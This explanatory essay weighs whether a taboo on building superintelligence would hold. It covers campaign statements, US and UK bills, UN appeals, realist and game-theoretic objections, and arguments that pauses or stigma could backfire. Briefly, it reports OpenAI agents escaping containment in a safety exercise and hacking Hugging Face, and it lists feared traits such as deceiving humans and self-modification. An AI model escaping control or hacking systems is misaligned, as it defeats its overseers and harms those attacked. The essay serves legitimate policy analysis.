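# Would a taboo on superintelligence hold, and could it do harm? Realist doubts and unintended effects

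## What a taboo on superintelligence would be, and how far one has formed

A taboo on superintelligence would be a shared conviction among governments, companies and the public that nobody may build an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people and beyond their control. Since 2025 a loose movement of campaigners, scientists and legislators has tried to create something like it, modelled on the taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons. Some critics expect such a taboo to collapse the first time it disadvantages a powerful state, while others fear that it would last and do damage.

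Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. A norm is a shared standard for how a given kind of actor should behave, such as the expectation that doctors keep their patients' secrets. Stigma is the social discredit attached to an activity and the people who do it, and it is the main penalty for breaking a norm that no court enforces. A taboo, such as the one on cannibalism, is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable and do not weigh the benefits of doing so.

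A taboo differs from a treaty, which binds only the states that join it and usually lets them leave. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, yet scholars who believe in a nuclear taboo hold that it restrains those same states. A taboo also differs from a law, which people can break without shame, as most drivers do when they occasionally speed. And it differs from ordinary caution, which ends once the risk falls or the reward rises far enough. Laws and treaties can strengthen a taboo, and campaigners often seek all three together, but a legislature can ban something that nobody feels is wrong.

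### Two generals

Suppose an adviser proposes a small nuclear strike on an enemy column. The general turns it down because the column is too spread out, fallout would drift over friendly troops, and conventional bombs would be enough. This general follows what political scientists call the logic of consequences, which means choosing by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option. A second general refuses even to consider the same proposal, on the grounds that an officer of a decent army does not do such things. This general follows the logic of appropriateness, which means choosing by asking what someone in one's position ought to do.

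An outsider could not tell the two generals apart, since neither drops the bomb. But if there were a dense target, a favourable wind and no conventional weapon that could reach the target, the first general might order the strike, while the second would still refuse. A long record of restraint is therefore weak evidence of a taboo, because the forbidden thing may never have looked useful enough. Real decision-makers also mix the two kinds of reasoning. A leader with no moral feeling about nuclear weapons may still be restrained by other people's taboo, because the leader expects disgrace abroad for using them.

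A company that holds back from building superintelligence because it fears losing control of its own system is in the first general's position. It could change its mind if it found a better method of control or if a rival was close behind. Campaigners for a taboo want developers and governments to be in the second general's position.

### A ban on building

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not owning them or building more. Nine states own them, and several are enlarging their arsenals. A superintelligence taboo would have to forbid building the system, because campaigners believe the danger starts once it exists. Unlike a warhead, which stays in its silo until someone launches it, a system that nobody controls might act without anyone deciding to use it.

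Breaches of a taboo on superintelligence would be much harder to detect than breaches of the nuclear taboo. Instruments around the world would register a nuclear explosion within minutes. AI models are trained on chips inside data centres, and from outside, a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. There is also no clear moment of breach, because capability rises by degrees and developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after training. A developer could cross the line without being sure it had done so, and outsiders could be even less sure.

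People who draft such bans have noticed the difficulty. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a model law written by the British campaign group ControlAI, relies on a good deal of surveillance. The government would designate suppliers of computing power, who would have to record who receives it, how much and for what purpose, and report any customer they suspect of an offence. The bill would also ban what it calls precursors, meaning capabilities and lines of research that indicate superintelligence is getting close or make it easier to build. A ban on using nuclear weapons needs no such list, because their use is easy to recognise.

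### The 2025 statement

The best-known text of the movement is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank and campaign group founded in 2014. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, they describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and note that many leading companies have openly made it their goal. The statement's website has listed 71,390 signatures, and the blogger Zvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement.

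According to the preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. This is a sensible aim for building a norm, because a researcher with private doubts is more likely to voice them, or to turn down a job, after learning that respected colleagues share them.

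The wording stops short of a taboo in one respect, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition and so describes a moratorium. A moratorium lets people argue about whether superintelligence has become safe enough, which a taboo would rule out. The wording also doesn't specify who would certify that scientists agree or that the public has bought in. The signatories absolutely reject only building superintelligence in the present state of knowledge.

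The statement is not binding, and the organisers' demands have since become more specific. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to require licensing, impose legal liability, exclude unsafe companies from its market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities. He singled out one capability, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems.

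### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The timing was partly due to an incident that Sanders referred to in his announcement. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

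*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The first test sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement, because a system could match people at many tasks without outperforming everyone at nearly everything. When the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the test as exceeding human cognitive ability.

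Unlike the statement, the bill would make its ban permanent. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The sponsors compare the prison term with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

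The most contested part is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also covers the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A hostile opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), argues that the ban would outlaw products already on the market, because the sponsors warned in their own press release that today's models can already hack computers and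 automate research to build smarter AI.

That criticism is sound. A ban on building superintelligence has to apply before the system is finished. But a taboo depends on people agreeing about what is monstrous, and a precursor test this broad forbids much that few people see that way.

The bill's supporters unexpectedly include several employees of leading AI companies, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse it, although the group campaigns on the same risks. It praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the session ends in January 2027. In preparation for that, Casar called in November for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at recursive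 self-improvement, which might also attract Republicans. Like Aguirre, Casar has moved from banning a level of intelligence, which inspectors would have to measure, towards banning a process they might recognise.

### The British bill

The British campaign has followed a similar course with less chance of success. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drew up the bill, and the version Sobel presented may differ in detail from the group's published draft. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, subvert or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. It is closer than the American wording to what campaigners fear,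 but a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a system met it before the damage was done.

The drafters have tried to write the second general's attitude into the criminal law, and several clauses in the draft read like a taboo turned into statute. A defendant could not plead that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind". The draft would bind the Crown, so the state could not exempt its own projects. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Recklessness would count as well as intent, and a court weighing recklessness would have to give no credit for extra precautions taken to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing one.

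On 11 September more than 70 members of both houses of parliament wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that the letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government had already declined to back the bill, telling reporters that it was not the right approach, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was set for 13 November. Bills from individual members very rarely become law because parliament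 gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### At the United Nations

Governments have made their strongest statements about AI at the United Nations, and those statements have mostly been about controlling it. On 16 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He added that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

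Five days later Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders from 20 countries backed it at its launch, and 26 countries had done so by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China were not among them. The leaders asked for mandatory safety testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). A government could sign the appeal and still welcome a superintelligence that passed the tests.

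Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and put independent oversight in place. Guterres repeated the call for a framework at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres likened AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which are dangerous industries that governments license and inspect. In the same speech, Guterres called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument for autonomous weapons. The framework remains a request that a secretary-general cannot oblige states to fulfil, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, eleven months before the deadline.

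### Campaign, norm or taboo

By the definitions above, no taboo on superintelligence exists. Where a taboo holds, people who break it hide what they did or call it something else, and respectable people do not argue for the forbidden act in public. AI companies announce superintelligence as their aim and use that aim to raise money. In September, President Donald Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN and told the same audience that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the British government's refusal was an ordinary policy judgement, and nobody involved seems to have found the question improper.

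A norm weaker than a taboo may be forming. Many governments now say that the most capable AI systems must stay under human control and that someone other than the developer should test them. This norm concerns how to build such systems, and the two countries that build most of them have not openly supported it. The call not to build superintelligence at all still comes from a campaign. It is large and has the support of legislators and some industry employees, but no major government backs it. The closest thing to stigma so far is the campaign's endorsement by a handful of people inside the laboratories.

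None of this settles what the campaign could become. If it produced a taboo, would the taboo hold once a powerful state could gain by breaking it? If it held, how would it affect the people and governments that kept trying to build superintelligence, and the research meant to make AI safe?

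## The realist and rational-choice case: prohibitions last while they pay

Realists expect a taboo on superintelligence to give way as soon as a powerful state sees an advantage in breaking it. Realism is the theory that states put their security and relative power first because there is no authority above them. Rational-choice theorists expect much the same, because they treat restraint as a bargain that each party keeps only while it benefits. Both groups doubt that people's horror at certain weapons, even if real, decides what a government does when it believes its safety is at stake.

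### Rules that mirror power

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known realist attack on international rules when Western governments hoped that organisations such as NATO would keep the peace after the Cold War. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) starts from five assumptions: no government stands above states; every state can do others some military harm; no state can be certain what another intends; states want above all to survive; and they think strategically about how to do it. Mearsheimer argues that under these conditions even a state that is not aggressive by nature will fear its neighbours, rely on itself for protection and try to gain power at their expense, because the strongest state is the safest. Some realists reject the last step and think that states mostly want to preserve the existing balance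 of power.

Mearsheimer defines institutions as sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and many of the theorists he criticises think these rules rest on shared norms. He argues that the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power, and that the rules have almost no independent effect. He thinks NATO helped prevent a third world war, but as a tool of American power against the Soviet Union. By the same reasoning, a norm against superintelligence would restrain small states that could not build it anyway, and the United States or China only while it suited them.

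Mearsheimer acknowledges that rivals make deals. He says the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements because the terms roughly matched the distribution of power and dealt with each side's fear of cheating. A ban on superintelligence would have trouble meeting the first condition. China would have a reason to refuse a ban that preserved the current American lead in AI, and the United States would have a reason to refuse one that let China catch up. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that American leaders have usually favoured arms control when they thought it would lock in an advantage, which is what Mearsheimer would predict.

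Mearsheimer also criticizes the scholars now known as constructivists, who hold that shared ideas and norms help shape how states see their interests. He asks them why some ideas win and others lose. By their own account, realism has dominated world politics for almost seven hundred years, and when they explain why it might now be weakening, they point to material changes such as nuclear arsenals and economic crises. Campaigners against superintelligence face the same question. If governments reject the technology because it really threatens them, the threat explains their restraint and the taboo adds little. The restraint should then weaken if the threat later seems to shrink. Mearsheimer does not rule out a middle position, in which a material danger gives rise to a norm that outlasts the danger.

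Mearsheimer has not softened his view. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) describes great-power competition over the past 226 years as endemic to the system of industrialised states. According to a summary in *India's World*, he counts nine great-power wars in the era of several great powers that ended in 1945, and contrasts that era with the Cold War, when the two superpowers competed intensely without fighting each other directly. But lasting rivalry does not prove that every prohibition fails. Neither superpower used a nuclear weapon in war during the Cold War, and realists and constructivists still disagree about why.

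### Refusing a deal that benefits both sides

Joseph Grieco, another American realist, explained why a state might reject an agreement that would leave it better off. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) responds to theorists who thought that cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation and that good monitoring could remove it. Grieco argued that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A partner may later become an enemy, and if it gained more from the deal, it could use that advantage in a conflict.

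He put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. When k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between old enemies.

Suppose two rivals consider a joint ban on a dangerous technology. The ban is worth 25 to the leader, which escapes the danger but gives up its lead. It is worth 60 to the follower, which escapes the danger and stops falling behind. If k is 1, the leader values the ban at 25 − (60 − 25), or −10, and refuses. The refusal leaves the leader 25 worse off in absolute terms and the follower 60 worse off, yet on Grieco's account the leader has acted sensibly. The follower, with the same k, values the ban at 60 + 35, or 95, and its eagerness to sign might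 itself alarm the leader.

The figures 25 and 60 come from a critic, Lieshout (1992), who used them in *Neo-institutional realism* to show that the formula is milder than the argument it is supposed to express. Grieco writes that states refuse whenever they expect a partner to gain more. But under the formula, if k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 24.5, or 0.5, and the leader barely accepts. The leader refuses only if k is above 25/35, or about 0.71. When the gap is small, only an extremely sensitive state would refuse.

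Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco neglects the status quo, meaning what happens to a state without a deal, matters more for superintelligence. A country facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally profits far more. With AI, the common enemy would be the uncontrolled system. Suppose both governments came to believe that racing would probably end in disaster, and this belief added 200 to the value each placed on the ban. The leader would gain 225 and the follower 260. The gap would still be 35, but the leader would now refuse only if k were above 6.4. The relative-gains objection is therefore strong when governments think the danger is modest or doubtful, but weak when they think it is grave, a condition that game theorists have explored in models of an AI race.

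Two further replies concern when states stop worrying about relative gains. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the worry is serious between two states but much weaker among many. When there are only two, any advantage one gains is a loss of position for the other. With many states of similar size, a country can find allies against any partner that grows too strong, and it falls behind the others if it turns down profitable deals that they accept. This argument offers little support for a ban, because the United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, and Snidal accepts that relative gains can still matter when a few states dominate.

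Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the worry about relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to a preference for being ahead. A state has to care about a rival's extra gains if the rival could use them to attack successfully, but it can accept them if war would be too damaging for either side to contemplate. In Grieco's terms, k depends on military technology and can change with it. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, recommends Powell's account and argues that the usual contrast between absolute and relative gains is muddled, because when states divide something in dispute, more for one means less for the other. When India accepted the existing border with China in a 1993 agreement, it got less than it wanted and China kept what it held, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

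Mearsheimer was unimpressed by both replies. He pointed out that real systems with several great powers have usually had five or six, often very unequal in power, and that the superpowers kept competing for advantage even when nuclear weapons had made war between them ruinous. He added that neither author gave a historical example, and that both relied on realist ideas, since the number of powers and the destructiveness of war are material facts.

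Powell's argument is still more useful for AI. Because of nuclear deterrence, a war between the United States and China would be disastrous for both today, which should make each less sensitive to the other's gains. A superintelligence that could find and disable the other side's nuclear forces would make war far less dangerous for the side that had it, so each would have more reason to worry about the other's gains. Nobody knows whether such a system is possible, but a government that thinks it might be has reason to behave as Grieco predicts.

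### Easy promises

The rational-choice case rests on what each party loses by obeying a prohibition and what happens to a party that breaks it. It does not require states to care about power above all.

In the early 1990s a group of legal scholars and political scientists noticed that states keep most of their treaties, although they are rarely punished for breaking them. They concluded that enforcement matters less than people think, and that most violations come from confusion or lack of means. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion. They argued that states choose which treaties to write and sign, and often write ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that states would keep more demanding treaties without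 enforcement.

They argued that what matters is an agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the stronger the temptation to cheat and the more enforcement it needs. Shallow agreements need almost no enforcement, so their success doesn't show whether a deep one could survive.

A superintelligence ban might be shallow for years, requiring little that states would not do anyway, and then suddenly become deep. While nobody knows how to build the system, a government can sign away the right to build it and lose nothing. Its compliance in those years would be weak evidence of what it would do once one of its own laboratories was a few months from success. The argument is limited, though, because Downs and colleagues compare behaviour under a treaty with what states would have done without it, and an older norm may already have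 changed what they would have done. A ban on biological weapons demands little of a government that does not want them, but this does not explain the government's lack of interest.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that democracies will enforce deep agreements at all. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, complained that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing treaties long after its opponents have stopped. It also mocked the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles gives this view some support. American officials dated Russia's forbidden tests to 2008 but did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Yet this demanding treaty worked for about two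 decades. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it, many of them new and highly valued by their armies, and let each other's inspectors watch.

### Inspections that expose the inspected

Arms races are puzzling even for people who think states are selfish, because two rivals that spend heavily on weapons and end up level could both have saved money by agreeing to stay level at a lower cost. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because a state must let its rival see enough to be sure that it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack it. Often no arrangement satisfies both requirements. Monitoring data that shows compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's announcement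 of a seminar by Vaynman.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 shows how this can defeat even an honest government. Under the proposal, each superpower would have let the other photograph its territory from the air. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, Soviet security at the time depended on hiding the country's weakness from the Americans. Even a Soviet leader with nothing illegal to hide would have had good reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and in the arms competition between the world wars.

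Anyone checking a ban on superintelligence would want to know where a country keeps its advanced chips and what it runs on them. The answers might also reveal where its armed forces do their computing, how its models work and how to sabotage them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why technologies with both civilian and military uses are so hard to control, looking at how easily an inspector can tell the two uses apart and how closely the technology is integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, so an inspector would need to look closely. Because AI is also closely integrated into both the economy and the armed forces, that inspection would expose many other secrets.

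Engineers have proposed ways to reduce the trade-off, such as chips that could confirm how much computing a customer has done without revealing what it was for. No pair of rival powers has yet relied on such chips for its security. A government that believes in a taboo may still doubt that its rival does, and without inspection it has no way to find out. This weakens the argument campaigners might make that a taboo needs less inspection than a treaty because it works through conviction.

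### Weapons that promise victory

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Realists and rational-choice theorists think technologies offering such a lead are especially hard to stigmatise, because stigma, like any punishment, works only if others can still impose it on the offender afterwards.

Suppose breaking a prohibition brings a state a single gain, g. Other countries then shun it and retaliate, at a cost of c in every later year. The state values each year at a fraction d of the year before. It does better to obey as long as

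g < dc / (1 − d)

If c is 5 and d is 0.9, the total punishment is 45, and a state that could gain 30 by cheating will keep its word. But if there is an even chance that cheating gives the state a decisive advantage, after which nobody can punish it, the expected punishment falls to 22.5. That is less than the gain of 30, so the state will cheat, even before counting the value of the victory. Mearsheimer makes the same point when he notes that a state betrayed in military matters may not survive to retaliate the next year, as it could after a broken trade deal.

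The calculation includes stigma only as a penalty that others impose, and has no term for moral conviction. Someone who holds a taboo would refuse to make the calculation. It also assumes that a state that builds superintelligence would keep the gains. If the state would probably lose control of what it built, g could be negative, and the state would not need a taboo to deter it.

### Crossbows, bullets and lasers

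Sceptics often argue from history that bans on weapons of modest military value have lasted while bans on valuable ones have failed. In 1899 the countries that signed a declaration at The Hague agreed not to use expanding bullets in wars among themselves. These bullets flatten inside the body and tear a wider wound, but ordinary rifle bullets disable soldiers well enough, and armies have mostly kept to the rule. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. That ban has held too, and a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead.

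The stock example of a failed prohibition is the ban on crossbows. In 1139 the Catholic Church's Second Lateran Council forbade their use against Christians on pain of excommunication. A crossbow let a man with fairly little training kill an armoured knight, and Christian rulers went on hiring crossbowmen. Richard I of England relied on them heavily, and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. In 1215 Magna Carta obliged King John to send his foreign crossbowmen home, because the barons objected to his mercenaries.

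The pattern is so neat that it may be circular. If a weapon counts as useful because states kept using it, and as useless because they gave it up, no case could contradict the theory. Researchers can avoid this only by measuring usefulness from evidence that predates the outcome, such as budgets, orders and what officers said when diplomats proposed the ban.

On that test the two successful bans look more impressive. The British army had developed expanding bullets at its arsenal in Dum Dum, near Calcutta, because its officers thought the older jacketed ones failed to stop a charging man. Britain defended them at The Hague and, like the United States, voted against the ban, but Britain accepted it in 1907. Police forces still use expanding bullets, because they stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. By 1995 the US Army was also close to buying a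 blinding laser that fitted on a rifle, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The Pentagon cancelled its weapon in the same month governments adopted the ban.

A realist could reply that these were small programmes and that nobody expected either weapon to decide a war. This is fair and not circular, because a programme's size is visible in advance. But it narrows the claim. States have given up weapons that their own soldiers wanted, though they did not expect those weapons to bring victory. The United States did not fully give up expanding bullets. It never joined the 1899 declaration, and its army adopted hollow-point pistol ammunition in the late 2010s.

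The crossbow is weaker evidence than it appears, because the weapon's usefulness is only one possible reason the ban failed. The Church had no inspectors or army to enforce the ban, which still allowed Christians to use crossbows against non-Christians. Such a weak ban might have failed even for a much less effective weapon. Three cases also cannot establish a theory if people remember them because they fit it. The rules on submarines, bombing and gas between the world wars offer a fairer test, because governments had planned for all three before the fighting began.

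The expected usefulness of advanced AI is enormous. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital investment in 2025, which is more than any government ever spent on blinding lasers. But most of that money goes into products that a ban on superintelligence could still allow. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) distinguished two races with China. One is for economic, military and geopolitical advantage through AI and resembles earlier rivalries. The other is an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. Spending on the first is poor evidence of how much a government would sacrifice to win the second.

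### Alibaba's roadmap

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the sceptics' case to superintelligence in October 2025, soon after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that a halt would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The evidence was a speech in which Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

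Wu announced the roadmap in a speech in Hangzhou in late September, about four weeks before the Statement came out on 22 October. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* places the speech "early last week", and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, dates that report to 4 October. Roussel and colleagues, who include the Future of Life Institute's chief executive and quote the argument in order to oppose it, mistakenly write that the announcement came shortly after the Statement.

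Wu spoke first, so his speech shows only that a large Chinese company was already aiming at superintelligence while American companies were doing the same. Had he spoken afterwards, the company might have looked as if it were speeding up as Americans called for a halt. The speech still supports part of Pethokoukis's argument, because if the United States stopped alone, it would have at least one well-funded rival that had publicly said it meant to go on.

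The speech is much weaker evidence about the Chinese state. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) treats it as a departure from the habits of Chinese technology executives, who usually talk about helping thousands of industries and seldom about surpassing humans. Alibaba's planned spending is also less striking than it sounds. Brookings reports that the $53 billion was to be spread over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Brookings also puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones, partly because US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. China could probably close a gap of that size during a long American halt, so the fear of losing the lead is reasonable, but that doesn't mean China would reach superintelligence soon after.

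The argument is also an objection to one country stopping by itself. It applies to the Sanders and Casar bill, because the bill's American ban would not wait for a worldwide one. It applies less to the Statement, which calls for a prohibition without confining it to one country.

Pethokoukis is also dismissive of the international version. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, an issue of his newsletter Faster, Please!, he called the premise of a recent scenario absurd because it relied on the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asked American readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful new AI in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The thought experiment shows why being second would feel dangerous. But China has been second ever since,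 and its government presumably feels that danger too, which might make it keener than the United States on a mutual halt. Grieco's formula also implies that the follower would be eager to sign and the leader would hold back. Wu's speech does not show whether Beijing would accept a ban that inspectors could verify. Finding out would take a serious American offer, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI.

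## The case that stigma could do harm even if it took hold

Other critics accept that stigma can change what people do, but expect it to deter the wrong people. Scientists with reputations to protect and companies that worry about safety might give up the work, while secretive generals and reckless founders carried on. Most of these critics were arguing against legal pauses, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a taboo.

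### Belrose's case against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The laboratories carried on, but the letter started an argument about what a real pause would do. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the fullest early case against a pause, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that it would make catastrophe more likely in three ways.

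Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, and that engineers make one safe by watching it go wrong, correcting it and watching again. A pause would confine alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as anyone could wish. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that proved mostly irrelevant to modern systems. She also thought that alignment and capabilities research were almost inseparable, so stopping one might stop the other.

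The second harm would come at the end of the pause. Belrose assumed that governments would restrict the training of larger models but not the improvement of chips, which have many other uses. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, developers would get 16 times as much for their money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. AI might then leap ahead suddenly, leaving little time to notice and fix mistakes. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such leaps.

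The third harm she described is the closest to an argument about stigma. She expected only some countries to join a pause and comply with it, because each government could gain so much by staying out or cheating. Illegal laboratories in participating countries would rent computing power abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause would pour money into AI to overtake the countries inside it. Safety researchers in participating countries would need official approval for their experiments. If the pause had strong public support, its members might be tempted to go to war with countries that kept developing AI.

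Belrose also thought AI was less dangerous than campaigners did. Developers can inspect and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network, which no parent can do with a child's brain. She argued that training would almost certainly eliminate any secret plan to do harm. Someone who rejects that optimism could accept all her predictions about a pause and still think its benefits would outweigh its harms.

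No government has imposed such a pause, so her predictions remain untested, but the first is now less convincing. If a pause began now, researchers would have plenty of misbehaviour to study in models far stronger than GPT-4, including agents like the ones that hacked Hugging Face. Her point about chips remains more convincing. It concerns a prohibition that ends, as the Statement on Superintelligence allows, whereas a taboo has no planned end, but a state that broke a taboo after twenty years could use the same cheap computing power.

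Readers challenged the essay when it appeared. Belrose had put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause because governments do not pause most new technologies. A commenter on the essay replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, and that the main question was whether other countries would join. On another forum, a critic defended a national pause as a stopgap on the way to international rules. Belrose asked whether the stopgap would be worse than no pause if those rules never came.

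In a note added at the top of the essay, Belrose called her opposition "disjunctive". She thought governments would probably never manage an effective global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

### Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, did as much as anyone to spread concern about superintelligence, mainly through his 2014 book of that name. By late 2023 he had begun to worry that the alarm could go too far. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* quotes him as fearing that it could act "like a big wrecking ball" and set off a "social stampede to say negative things about AI". He said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He still thought people were slightly too unconcerned, however, and *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on his interview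 with the British magazine UnHerd, reports that he considered a permanent halt unlikely.

In the same UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that existential risk includes becoming permanently stuck in a condition far worse than humanity could have reached, as well as extinction. On that definition, a ban that nobody could ever lift might be an existential catastrophe. A taboo is more likely than a statute to become impossible to lift, because people who hold one may distrust anyone who claims to have found a safe method.

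Bostrom went further in February 2026. The abstract of his paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,000 years if it arrives and goes well. Counting only expected years of life, that person gains from building it if the chance of disaster is below 96%, because 4% of 1,000 years is 40 years. Bostrom's models also allow for safety improving over time, give less weight to distant years and value each additional year of life less, and they still suggest that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

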